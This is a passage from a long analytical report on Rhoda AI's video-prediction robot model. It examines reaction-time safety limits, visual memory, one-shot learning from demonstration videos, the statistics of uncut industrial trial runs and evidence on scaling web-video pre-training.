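Steady motion is also manageable, because the model can predict it. A part on a conveyor belt moving at 30 cm per second travels 7.5 to 15 cm during the reaction time, but a good prediction will show where the part will be, and the gripper can aim for that spot. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated LingBot-VA 2.0 handling objects on a moving conveyor and playing air hockey, though they gave no success rates. An unexpected stop is harder to handle, because the gripper keeps heading for a spot the part will never reach.

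Falling objects are much harder. A cup that slips from the gripper falls about 31 cm in 250 ms and 1.2 metres in 500 ms, so it will often hit the floor before the robot responds. Unexpected contact is also a problem, because a gripper moving at 10 cm per second would push 2.5 to 5 cm further into an obstacle before a new prediction could stop it. That is enough to break a part, so the low-level controller has to limit the force in the meantime.

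The same applies to people. An arm moving at 50 cm per second travels 12.5 to 25 cm before the video model can change its course, and the model might also predict the person's movement incorrectly. A factory therefore needs protective sensors and an emergency stop that work independently of the model. Wooten told Koetsier that every robot on a factory or warehouse floor must have an emergency stop to be certified, and gave this as one reason for building a robot on wheels, because a robot on legs might fall on someone when its motors cut out.

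## Long visual memory and learning from one demonstration

Even with quick predictions, a robot can still choose the wrong step if its latest images don't show which one comes next. Suppose a robot processes returned clothes by opening each package, inspecting and folding the garment, repacking it and dropping the package in a bin. A closed package on the table may have just arrived or just been repacked. If the two look alike, a policy that receives only the last few frames has to treat them the same way.

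Roboticists call this state aliasing. If the operators opened half of the closed packages in the recordings and binned the other half, the policy learns to give each action a 50% probability. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the missing information is in the past.

Robots without memory fall back on guessing. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.6 on tasks that depend on earlier events. When a person had put an object in one of four drawers, the VLA opened the right one 25% of the time. When it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder, it was right 50% of the time. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 90 tasks, 80 of which hide something the robot needs to remember. A version of π0.5 without any history was tested on 14 of the tasks and succeeded in 21%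 of attempts.

### Rhoda's memory demonstrations

Rhoda AI presents long memory as one of the DVA's main advantages, and its research post shows two tests of it. The first is the shell game. Someone hides an object under one of several cups and swaps the cups several times, and the robot has to find the object. The cups look the same at the end, so with three cups a guess would be right a third of the time. The robot has to remember where the object started and follow every swap. If it followed each swap correctly 95% of the time, it would follow five in a row only 77% of the time. It also needs closely spaced frames, because a model that kept one frame every three seconds could miss a whole swap.

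The second test is returns processing, from unpacking an item to putting it in a bin. Rhoda compared its model with a version limited to 8 frames. The limited version repeated steps it had already finished, even though 8 frames is more than most VLAs use. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most VLAs take only the current image, and that models that take more typically use two to eight.

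This comparison is more informative than the shell game because it suggests that memory caused the improvement. But neither demonstration seems to have a published success rate, so it is unclear how often the full model also repeats a step.

Rhoda says the memory holds hundreds of frames. The time this covers depends on the frame rate, and the three rates below are assumptions. LingBot-VA used 12.5 frames per second in simulation, and 30 is common for cameras.

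| Assumed frame rate | 8 frames | 300 frames | 900 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per second | 1.6 s | 60 s | 3 minutes |
| 12.5 per second | 0.64 s | 24 s | 72 s |
| 30 per second | 0.27 s | 10 s | 30 s |

If processing one return takes two minutes, that is 1,500 frames at 12.5 per second, which is more than "hundreds". But the model may not need all of them. To recognise that a closed package is finished, it only needs the frames from a few seconds earlier that show the packing. It would need a longer history to retain information about a defect seen at the start of the job.

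### Memory in other robot models

LingBot-VA, Robbyant's causal video model, is similar enough to Rhoda's design to be a useful comparison, and it does have published results. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* describes two tests. In one, the robot had to wipe a plate exactly six times. In the other, it opened the right-hand of two boxes, found it empty, and then had to open the left one rather than try the right one again. LingBot-VA succeeded every time in both tests, while π0.5 succeeded 47% of the time in one and 50% in the other. This makes Rhoda's demonstrations more believable, since both systems predict video from a stored history of real frames. But counting to six and choosing between two boxes require much less memory than following cups through several swaps.

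VLAs can have memory too. Torne and colleagues gave π0.6 a video history of up to 18 frames, spread over 54 seconds, and a written summary that the model updates as it works. The summary might record that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet and picked up a bowl. With both, the robot could do jobs that require up to 15 minutes of memory, including cleaning a kitchen. Without the video history, it sometimes kept wiping the same surface because it couldn't tell how long it had been wiping. It lost track of earlier steps and left doors open when it didn't have the summary.

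Listing every past instruction worked much worse than the summaries. Human operators usually pick up a bowl on the first try, so the training data rarely contain the same instruction several times in a row. A real robot may fail three times, which produces a list unlike anything in the training data. The summary avoids this problem because it changes only after the bowl is in the gripper.

Written notes would probably be enough for much of returns processing, where the robot mainly needs to track which of five steps it has finished. LingBot-VA 2.0 (Zhang et al.) takes a similar approach, with a separate planner that keeps a written list of completed steps and gives the video model its next instruction. A few lines of text take far less storage than hundreds of frames. Rhoda's visual memory has a clearer advantage when the important detail is hard to put into words, such as the exact angle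 of a grasp that just slipped.

Jiang's team, from NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, went further and gave a VLA about five minutes of visual history. Their system, RoboTTT, compresses this history into the weights of a small network inside the main one, updating those weights while the robot works. The time per prediction therefore doesn't grow with the history, as it would with a key-value cache.

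The researchers trained versions of RoboTTT on different lengths of history and tested them on three assembly jobs that take one to five minutes. The average step-completion score was 43.9% with about half a minute of history and 71.5% with more than four minutes. The researchers think the versions with shorter histories did badly partly because the jobs lasted longer than any history they had trained on. The same problem could affect Rhoda's model if most of its web videos are short, though long robot recordings in post-training might make up for it.

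Giving a robot more history can also make it perform worse. On one of the three jobs, assembling a toy vehicle, NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 scored 57% with only the current image and 39.5% when the researchers added one past frame. Consecutive movements in a demonstration are usually similar, so a network that receives past frames can learn to continue its last movement instead of responding to the scene. Torne and colleagues avoided this drop, and they largely credit their varied pre-training data, which included internet video. When they added the video memory only in post-training, the robot used it noticeably less well. Both findings favour Rhoda's decision to train on long video histories from the beginning.

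A robot with memory can also go wrong when someone undoes its work. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* lists this among the limitations of LingBot-VA, since a model that relies on its history may continue as if the earlier step were still complete. Jiang's team tested for this by removing a part that the robot had just installed. RoboTTT put the part back in 33 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 for GR00T N1.7 without history and 8 with one past frame. All the models had trained on 30 minutes of recordings that showed such interruptions, so a robot without that training might do worse. These interruptions are common in factories and would be a harder test of Rhoda's memory than an undisturbed run.

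### A demonstration as part of the context

The same memory can hold a video of a person doing the task once. The system places the video in the model's context, and the robot then tries to do the same, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became well known through the language model GPT-3. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives an example in text. If a prompt contains the name of the author of *Romeo and Juliet* and then the question of who wrote *War and Peace*, a language model completes the pattern with Leo Tolstoy.

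For a video predictor, this needs very little change. If v₁ … vₖ are the frames of the demonstration and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are the robot's own frames so far, the model predicts the next one from both:

p(xᵢ | v₁ … vₖ, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The model has to infer what the person was trying to do, match the person's objects to those in front of the robot, and work out how much of the task the robot has done. The demonstration also takes up part of the model's context. If that context holds 300 frames at 12.5 per second, an 18-second demonstration leaves only six seconds for the robot's own history.

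Rhoda AI shows two examples. In the first, the robot has to sort items the way a person has just demonstrated. Rhoda trained the model on about a dozen objects on one table, then tried it with new objects in an office. This tests whether the model can infer the sorting rule from the video when the objects and surroundings are unfamiliar. The movements are less of a challenge, because picking up and putting down a new object is much the same as for a familiar one.

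In the second, the robot copies a drawing, and the order of the strokes matters. A person can draw a house starting with the roof or the walls, and the finished picture looks the same. The model therefore has to use the whole demonstration rather than only its last frame.

Rhoda doesn't appear to have published success rates for these tests either. A few successful videos are weak evidence, especially for sorting. A robot that ignored the demonstration and chose between two bins at random would sort five items correctly about 3% of the time, and one that could tell the right bin from the item itself would succeed much more often.

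### Does the robot use the demonstration?

A robot can succeed without using the demonstration video. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entangle* with a model that predicts video and actions together. On seven simulated tasks missing from its training data, the model succeeded 69.5% of the time after receiving one human video, compared with 46.2% for a version trained without human videos. The version without videos did slightly better at putting bread in a basket, at 92.7% against 90.3%, because the scene makes the goal obvious. It succeeded only 2.3% of the time at stacking three blocks, compared with 70.3% for the full model.

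Drawing is therefore the better of Rhoda's two tests, because a blank page gives no clue about the first stroke. A sorting test can be just as good if the demonstration contradicts what the model learned in training. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with LingBot-VA 2.0, which they say follows the DVA in using video demonstrations. In training, a white paper cup always went on a white plate. In one of the four new tasks, a person put the cup on a silver plate, and the robot did the same. The researchers also give no success rates.

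Entangle learned to follow demonstrations from about 21,300 pairs of human and robot videos. The researchers made most pairs by using a video generator to replace the robot's arms with human ones, so both videos show the same movements at the same moments. When they instead paired each robot recording with a different recording of the same task, the average score on six new tasks with a real robot fell from 83.5 to 41.3 out of 100, and the score for wringing a towel fell from 76 to 7. Loosely matched videos teach the model much less about how to perform a task, though they still show what the task is.

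A robot can also follow a demonstration too closely. Xiang's team showed Entangle a video of a person passing a pen from one hand to the other and placing it in a holder, then gave the robot an empty table. The robot went through the whole handover with nothing in its grippers. This shows that the model was using the video, but a factory robot should stop when the part is missing.

### How much one demonstration is worth

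Jiang's team tested whether a robot could assemble an electrical circuit in an arrangement absent from its training data. The written instruction was the same for every arrangement, so only the human video showed which one to build. RoboTTT completed 6 of 10 circuits, while a model with a different kind of memory completed none. Some of RoboTTT's weights change as it processes the video, so this isn't in-context learning with completely fixed weights.

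With all its weights fixed, Generalist's GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Most of these demonstrations came from handheld grippers and included the movements as well as the images, which makes the problem easier than learning from video alone. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, the success rate rose to 83%.

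The longest tasks come from the US company Skild AI, whose *Introducing S1* describes a model that can pot a plant or cook pancakes from one video, although neither task was in its training data. Some of these tasks last ten minutes. For the plant, the robot started moving 11 minutes after filming began. S1 completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, while a version given written instructions completed 9%.

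That 66% is the success rate for a single step, and people helped the robot recover from failures so that the researchers could grade the later steps. If a job had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish without help in fewer than 2% of attempts. Robots sometimes recover by themselves, so the real figure may be higher, but S1 is still much less reliable over a whole job than on a single step.

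Skild AI also measured how much ordinary post-training one video replaces. The version with written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's result from a single demonstration. At two minutes each, those would take nearly 13 hours, close to the ten hours Rhoda says it needs for a new task. With 2,000 demonstrations, it overtook S1 and reached 86%.

Learning from one video may require a lot of earlier robot data. On familiar tasks, the version of S1 trained on 1,000 hours of data scored 43% when given a video, while its counterpart scored 53% with written instructions. The video version did better than its counterpart only with more data, and Skild trained the largest one on 100,000 hours. If Rhoda's model can learn new tasks from one video after far less robot training, that would be strong evidence for the value of web video. Sorting new objects after training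 on a dozen others is a much narrower test than potting a plant.

One-shot learning would be most useful to Rhoda in warehouses where new items arrive too often to post-train the robot on each one. The published success rates are too low for a robot to do that work unattended. For now, a customer could use a single video to find out whether a robot can handle a job at all before paying for full post-training.

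## What the robots did in industrial trials

Rhoda still trains its robots for customers' jobs on hours of robot data rather than a single demonstration video. Its March 2026 research post shows robots doing two industrial jobs they learned this way, each filmed in one long, uncut video. Its press release also describes a manufacturing test, but in much less detail.

| Trial | Robot data for the task | What Rhoda reports |
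|---|---|---|
| Decanting bearings | 11 hours | 10 kg boxes; uncut run of 1.5 hours |
| Breaking down containers | 17 hours | Containers of about 50 pounds (23 kg) each; uncut run of 160 minutes |
| Processing components | Not stated | Under two minutes per cycle with no human intervention; customer's targets exceeded |

Decanting means moving goods from the packages they arrived in to the containers that a factory or warehouse uses. It is hard to pre-program because cardboard bends differently each time and the contents shift when a box tilts. Bearings add another difficulty because they are heavy for their size. A 10 kg box becomes much lighter as it empties, so the arm has to adjust its force.

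The containers in the other job weighed more than twice as much as the boxes, so small errors in translating video into motion mattered more. If such errors often made the robot fail, it would probably have failed at least once during the 160-minute run. So the run is decent evidence that Rhoda AI's translator and low-level controller can handle heavy loads, at least on this job.

Rhoda says a new task can require as little as ten hours of data. Decanting used close to that amount, but the container job used 70% more. For both jobs, the training recordings are roughly seven times as long as the published run.

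Rhoda AI doesn't identify the component, customer or targets in the third trial. A customer may set easier targets for an experimental robot than for a machine it has bought. The robot's speed is more informative. At two minutes per cycle, it completes 30 cycles an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour shift.

This test may have been the decanting job, since bearings are components, but Rhoda doesn't say they are the same. SiliconANGLE also mentions successful tests with an automotive firm, which could be one of these three trials or a fourth. Public sources therefore describe at least two industrial jobs and perhaps four.

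### What an uncut video shows

A company can make a robot look better than it is by speeding up the video or cutting the moments when an engineer reaches in to straighten a box. An uncut video at normal speed lets viewers time each cycle, count the dropped objects and see whether the robot slows down.

A long run also reveals problems that a two-minute clip would miss, such as scraps of packaging that pile up until they block the gripper. It tests the model's memory too. If the memory covers 72 seconds, a 90-minute run would replace its entire contents 75 times.

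But viewers can't see the runs that a company doesn't publish. Suppose a robot needs help in one cycle out of 20. It would get through 45 cycles without help about 10% of the time. If the company filmed ten such runs, there would be a 65% chance that at least one needed no help. The company could get an impressive video this way without faking anything.

Intervention counts can also miss mistakes that nobody steps in to correct. A robot may tear a carton or leave a bearing in the packaging, and the customer has to deal with it later. People may still bring the full boxes and take away the empty ones, so that work isn't automated. A video of the robot alone can't rule out remote control, so viewers have to trust the company on that.

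It also matters how varied the boxes were, because 45 identical boxes are a much easier test than 45 of different sizes, some crushed or taped twice. Wooten told Koetsier that reliability is a special case of generalisation, because a reliable robot has to handle every version of the task that turns up. By that standard, a short run with varied boxes could be better evidence than a long run with identical ones.

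### How much 45 clean cycles would prove

Even a perfect run leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a robot needs help, and the amount depends on the number of cycles. If each box took two minutes, the upper limit from the component test, the 1.5-hour decanting run contained 45 cycles.

Let *p* be the probability that the robot needs help in any one cycle. If the cycles are independent, the probability of *n* cycles in a row without help is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to find an upper limit is to look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

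(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 45 clean cycles, the limit is about 3/45, or 6.7%. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 45 cycles are too few to rule out that the robot needs help with one box in 15.

The limits change considerably with the assumed cycle time:

| Assumed time per cycle | Decanting run: cycles and upper limit | Container run: cycles and upper limit |
|---|---|---|
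| 1 minute | 90 cycles, 3.3% | 160 cycles, 1.9% |
| 2 minutes | 45 cycles, 6.7% | 80 cycles, 3.8% |
| 4 minutes | 22 cycles, 13.6% | 40 cycles, 7.5% |

All of these limits assume that the robot had no help and that Rhoda didn't pick the run from several. They also apply only to similar boxes under similar conditions, so an afternoon without failures on one delivery of boxes is little guide to how the robot would perform if the supplier changed the packaging.

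A robot that needed help in 6.7% of cycles would need it 16 times in a 240-cycle shift. That might still be useful, because if each problem took two minutes to fix, one person could look after ten robots by spending about five hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift helping them. The factory would save a lot of labour, though it couldn't run the robots unattended overnight.

The cost of a failure matters as much as its frequency. Wooten says staffing a workstation costs upwards of $200,000 or $300,000 a year in places that run three shifts a day. If a person also takes two minutes per cycle, a station running around the clock completes about 260,000 cycles a year, so labour costs roughly a dollar per cycle. A jam that someone clears in two minutes costs very little, but dropping a box and ruining $100 worth of bearings cancels the labour savings from about 100 successful cycles.

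Showing that a robot needs help in fewer than 1% of cycles would take about 300 cycles without help, or ten hours at two minutes each. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cycles, or 100 hours. Rhoda's robots may well have worked that long in total, but the company doesn't appear to have published counts of attempts and failures, except in a controlled study of one industrial task in September 2026.

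### Reliability figures from other companies

Figure's humanoid robots at BMW provide a much larger sample. They worked daily shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Robots Train in Factories First*. Figure reports an accuracy above 99%, though even 99% accuracy would mean about 900 errors. Loading parts is more repetitive than opening and emptying boxes.

Sacra also points out that in a factory, a remote operator can take over when a robot gets stuck. The customer still gets the work done, and the developer gets training data from each intervention. A satisfied customer is therefore weak evidence that a robot works by itself, unless the company also reports how often people stepped in, as Rhoda did for the component test.

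The Chinese company AgiBot has shown its robots working over a much longer period than Rhoda has. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!*, reports that AgiBot's G2 robots worked in a real factory during a six-day livestream, with a success rate close to 100%. A livestream makes it harder to show only the best run, because viewers are watching before anyone knows the result. But "close to 100%" can cover very different failure rates. At 240 cycles per shift, a 99.5% success rate means more than one failure per shift, while 99.95% means about one every eight shifts.

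An earlier AgiBot model moved more than 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Carrying boxes requires much less dexterity than emptying them.

AgiBot's robots did worse in a shop. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a 24-hour shift in November 2026, when six of them handled 1,730 tasks between them in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished the shift, but one couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock the shelves. If those were the only two failures, the robots succeeded at 99.9% of their tasks, even though a third of them didn't finish the shift. A success rate per task can therefore look excellent even when the failures are serious.

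That same week, Xiaomi ran two humanoids through an eight-hour factory shift and reported no malfunctions, but declined to disclose how many parts they sorted. Without that number, nobody can calculate an upper limit on their failure rate, and Rhoda's two long runs have the same problem. Neely recommends that buyers ask for a log of exceptions that records how often the robot stops, what it does then, and who notices. Buyers would learn more from such a log from one of Rhoda's customers than from another long video.

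Results also depend heavily on the surroundings. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its robots on housework in 30 unfamiliar homes, and that they succeeded in 56% of trials, counting only those in which the robot completed the whole task. The jobs and the homes differed from the BMW work in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. The gap still supports Rhoda's decision to begin with factories and warehouses, where Wooten expects the variation to stay within limits and maintenance staff are already on site.

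### Why Rhoda started with industrial arms

Rhoda first looked for a humanoid robot to buy. Wooten told Koetsier that the company surveyed more than 120 hardware options and found that many humanoids fell short on reliability, safety and payload (the weight a robot can carry). Many could carry only about 3 kg. Some makers advertised 10 kg, but their robots could lift that much only briefly, not all day. Such robots couldn't have done either of the jobs in Rhoda's long videos.

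The company chose a seven-joint industrial arm instead. It can carry the loads Rhoda needs, and its maker has already certified it for factories and warehouses. That certification doesn't cover the whole workstation, so someone still has to assess the safety of the gripper, the load and the software, including a model that moves the arm in ways nobody can predict exactly.

The main drawback of these arms is their limited reach. They usually stand on a fixed platform, so the work has to come to them. The robot Rhoda is building will move on wheels, which Wooten says are faster and more reliable than legs and can carry more weight and a larger battery.

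Singh gave three requirements for the new machine in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises. It has to lift 25 kg continuously through a full working day, last three years, and have "linear kinematics" that an AI model can accurately simulate. The containers in the 160-minute run weighed only slightly less than 25 kg. If the 25 kg includes the gripper, the gripper can weigh little more than 2 kg, unless two arms share the load.

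Rhoda's two uncut runs total just over four hours, so they offer almost no evidence of durability over three years of round-the-clock work, which is about 26,000 hours. An established industrial arm's record in other factories provides that evidence, but Rhoda's own robot will start without such a record.

Singh's third requirement, linear kinematics, matters most to the DVA. No arm with rotating joints has strictly linear kinematics, because the same turn of a joint moves the gripper in different directions depending on the arm's position. Singh seems to mean a stiff mechanism that responds to the same command in the same way each time. If a joint contains a spring or an elastic cable, the gripper lags behind the motor by an amount that depends on the load. The inverse dynamics model would then have to learn different commands for the same movement with a full box and an empty one, which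 would probably take more robot data.

The design also has to be safe when an emergency stop cuts power to the motors. Wheels keep the robot upright, and brakes in the joints can hold the arms in place, but a gripper that relies on power to hold an object could drop a 23 kg container on someone's foot.

Singh said Rhoda will also offer its model as an online service for machines other than its own robot, including KUKA industrial arms that customers already own.

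### Deployment status

Rhoda's public statements are clearer about tests than about regular commercial work. In March Rhoda AI said its technology had operated autonomously "in production environments", and that it would use some of its new funding to expand deployments and customer pilots. Wooten described the work up to July as proofs of concept, and said Rhoda would ship its model into production on industrial arms "this year".

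Epoch AI's *where autonomy works evaluating robot capabilities in 2026* defines a pilot deployment as real-world use with a limited scope, while a production deployment also requires proven economic value and meeting the field's safety and quality standards. On the public evidence, Rhoda has reached at most the pilot stage. Exceeding one customer's targets suggests that the robot could be worth paying for, but doesn't show that it remains so after months of work.

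As of early December 2026, Rhoda doesn't appear to have named a customer or announced that the planned production robots have started work. There seems to be no independent report of how its robots perform in a factory. Customers may have good reasons to keep such trials private, and a shipment late in the year could easily go unannounced for a while.

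## Whether more web-video training makes better robots

The customer trials tested finished systems, so they can't show how much of the robots' skill came from web video. To find out, researchers have to train several versions of a video model with different amounts of pre-training, then give each the same robot data. In September 2026 a Rhoda team led by Tongzhou Mu published a study of this kind, *Does Scaling Web-Video Pre-training Help Real Robots Do Real Work?*

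The team compared seven checkpoints (saved versions of pre-trained models) across four model sizes. They tested one size at 8%, 18%, 37% and 100% of its full compute, the amount of calculation used in training. At a fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to how much video the model processes, so the least-trained version had processed about a twelfth as much as the fully trained one. The team post-trained each checkpoint on one industrial task and measured the share of trials in which the robot met every requirement within 100 seconds.

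This score is strict. A robot that does everything correctly but takes 101 seconds fails, just like one that drops the part. The score can also make small improvements look large. If a task has five independent requirements, a robot that meets each one 90% of the time passes 59% of trials, while one that meets each 95% of the time passes 77%. But the score is close to what a factory cares about, since a customer has little use for a partly finished job.

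### Measuring prediction with DINO FD

The team also used DINO FD to measure how well each checkpoint predicted web videos that it hadn't trained on. DINO FD compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. Comparing pixels would work poorly, because a reasonable prediction can still differ from what happened next.

DINO is a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which reflect the objects and shapes in it more than the exact pixels. Researchers run both collections through DINO and calculate two things for each: the mean of every feature (μ), and a table of how much the features vary and which ones vary together (the covariance matrix Σ). The Fréchet distance, the "FD" in the name, combines them. With *r* for real and *g* for generated, its usual form is:

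FD = ‖μᵣ − μg‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½)

"Tr" means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to:

FD = (μᵣ − μg)² + (σᵣ − σg)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the real videos have a mean of 5 and a spread of 2, and the generated ones have a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. If the means and spreads were identical, the distance would be zero. The second term increases the distance when a model's videos are too much alike, such as when it always shows the balanced ball rolling left.

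Because the distance compares whole collections, it can miss serious mistakes. If a model swapped its continuations of two videos, the collection would contain the same images and the distance wouldn't change. But a robot couldn't use the swapped continuations, because it needs predictions that follow from its own camera images.

### Does better video prediction mean better robots?

In Rhoda's study, checkpoints that predicted unseen web video better also tended to do better on the robot task. This relationship is useful to the company because engineers can calculate DINO FD, the video-prediction score, without running a robot. It also supports the central idea of the DVA, since most web video has nothing to do with factory work.

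But with only seven checkpoints, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and these seven aren't fully independent because four are the same size. Larger models and longer training also tend to improve many abilities at once, so better video prediction may have accompanied better robot control without causing it. Comparing two models with the same size and compute but different DINO FD scores would be a better test.

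Other groups have found similar patterns with measures closer to robot work. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that a model trained on first-person video of people using their hands had an error in predicting human hand movements that correlated strongly with a real robot's later performance. *Ropedia W0* (2026) reports that predictions of unseen human video improved steadily with more hours of training video, and improved further with a larger model. The *Ropedia W0* results measure only the quality of the predicted video, so they don't show whether a robot would do better.

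There is also evidence that a model can get better at predicting video without learning much about the objects a robot has to handle. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, increased the first-person video used to train a model from 300 to 30,000 hours. They gave each model the person's movements and asked it to predict the resulting video. Then they outlined the hands and the handled objects in the real and predicted frames, and measured how well the outlines matched:

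overlap score = area in both outlines ÷ area in either outline

The models predicted hands well but objects much less accurately. In one example, the best model placed a pair of hands almost exactly right but gave the paper they were folding the wrong shape throughout. Training on 100 times as much video raised the object score by 0.10 for one model and 0.14 for a larger one. Even a perfect prediction would score only about 0.90 because of errors in tracking the outlines.

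Dong and colleagues also note that the usual measures of generated video, including a Fréchet distance for video, reflect how good it looks rather than whether the objects move correctly. DINO FD may have the same weakness, but it could still rank Rhoda's checkpoints correctly, because they came from similar training and probably improved in similar ways. Using it to choose between two training methods would be riskier. In Dong's study, a method that put more weight on the moving objects raised the level at which object accuracy stopped improving, which more data alone hadn't done.

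### Trading demonstrations for pre-training

In Rhoda's tests, the compute budget made a bigger difference when there was less robot data. Across three budgets, success rates differed by up to 8 percentage points when the team used all the demonstrations, and by up to 31 points when it used a quarter of them.

If that difference is real, a model pre-trained on more web video needs fewer demonstrations of a task, and more demonstrations can partly make up for less pre-training. This would suit Rhoda's business, because the company pays for pre-training once but has to record demonstrations for every new task. Cutting the recordings from ten hours per task to two and a half would save 750 hours over 100 tasks.

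The 31-point gap is between models that all had the same quarter of the demonstrations, so it doesn't show that a quarter is enough. Even the best of them might do much worse than it would with the full set. The 8-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that pre-training stops mattering. If all three models were close to the highest score the task allows, they would have had little room to differ.

The researchers report a p-value of 0.07. This means that if pre-training had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93% probability that the effect is real. The conventional cutoff is 5%, but 5% and 7% differ little in practice, and either would be weak support for a surprising claim.

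Robot experiments often have too few trials to measure small gaps between models precisely. If each of two models has 20 trials and succeeds in about half of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 31 points. Reducing it to 8 points would take about 300 trials per model. The claim also depends on how much the gap grew, from 8 to 31 points, and that growth is less certain than either gap alone. Repeating the study with more trials and a few different tasks would resolve much of this uncertainty.

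The result is more believable because it fits the Cosmos Policy experiments, where removing video pre-training hurt performance most on a real-world task with few demonstrations. Pre-training should help most when the robot data cover the least of what the model needs to learn.

Rhoda's study supports the claim that web video may reduce the number of demonstrations a new task requires. It does not show that video can replace robot data, because every model in the study still needed demonstrations of the task.

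### Results from first-person video

The largest gains come from groups that train on first-person video, usually from cameras that people wear while working with their hands. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a robot model from Joy Future Academy that predicts both video and actions. Its developers trained four versions, gave them all the same final training on DROID, a public robot dataset, and tested them on 12 tasks without any demonstrations of those tasks. Each task had ten trials, and in four of those trials the researchers changed the surroundings with glare, flashing lights, new tablecloths or distracting objects.

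| Training before DROID | 8 standard tasks | 4 altered tasks | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, a ready-made video generator | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| Wan2.2 and 6,000 hours of data from several robots | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, and 60,000 hours of first-person video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, and 120,000 hours of first-person video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

Of the 41.7-point total improvement, 10 points came from the robot data and 31.7 from the first-person video, which had no action labels. The table shows how much first-person video adds to a model already trained on general video. It doesn't measure the value of video pre-training as a whole, because even the weakest version started from a video generator.

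Doubling the first-person video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours added 5 percentage points on the standard tasks and 22.5 on the altered ones, which again suggests that more video helps most where the robot data are least adequate. But the 22.5-point gain is nine more successes in 40 trials. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07, the same as for Rhoda's result. The improvement from adding the first 60,000 hours is larger and more convincing.

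The US company Dyna Robotics has tested the effect of more video at the largest scale. According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, it trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of first-person video. After robot post-training, the model scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively on 14 tasks. Dyna Robotics (2026) said in a press release that performance improves smoothly "with every added hour of human data, without hitting plateaus".

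Scores keep rising with more video, but each step takes ten times as much. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours added 17 points, and going from 100,000 to a million added 8. Individual tasks can improve very unevenly, so the average can rise fairly steadily while the task a customer wants stays at zero. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox at any of the first three data sizes, then succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours.

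*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the first-person video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. The success rate in simulation rose from 39.6% to 45.4% for a model that predicts video and actions, and from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA. With 240 trials for each score, chance could easily produce either difference. The collection was also tiny compared with those used for ZimaBlue or DYNA-2, so these results don't contradict the larger gains.

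The detailed measurements in the same study are more informative. With more human video, the models made smaller errors in predicting where a robot's wrist should go. For the video-and-action model, the error on recordings from a real two-handed robot fell by 18.8%. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and estimates of finger movements from video are too inaccurate. Goldberg's doubts about recovering precise finger movements from video still seem justified. The problem matters less to Rhoda while its robots use simple grippers, but will matter more if they get the hand the company is developing.

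### More computing or more varied video?

A model that trains on more video usually trains for longer too, so it can be hard to tell which helped. Rhoda's study varied the compute budget, so its results can't show whether a larger collection of videos would help a model that trains for the same length of time.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) separates the two better. Its developers pre-trained versions of a robot model on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of first-person video. They kept the robot data and the number of training steps the same, so versions with less video repeated it more often. Success on four real tasks, with 20 trials each, rose with each increase in video, so new footage helped more than repeating old footage. Unlike most web videos, these came with records of hand movements, which the model also learned from.

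Variety seems to matter as well as volume. Yuan and colleagues compared training on a mixture of video sources with training on roughly the same amount of video from a single dataset. Errors in wrist movement were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large with the single dataset. They caution that a difference in the robot supervision accounts for part of this gap. The result is still encouraging for Rhoda, since the web is likely to be more varied than any collection of first-person recordings.

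Continuing to predict video during robot training can also help. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) compares two versions of a robot model that started from the same pre-trained video network and learned to assemble kits of soft parts. The version that kept learning to predict video succeeded in all 20 trials, while the one that learned only actions succeeded in 13. This 35-point gap is about the size of Rhoda's, but its p-value is below 0.01 because a gap this size is less likely to arise by chance when one score is perfect. The result supports Rhoda's decision to keep video prediction as the objective in post-training, though it concerns a different architecture.

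### How close the video is to robot work

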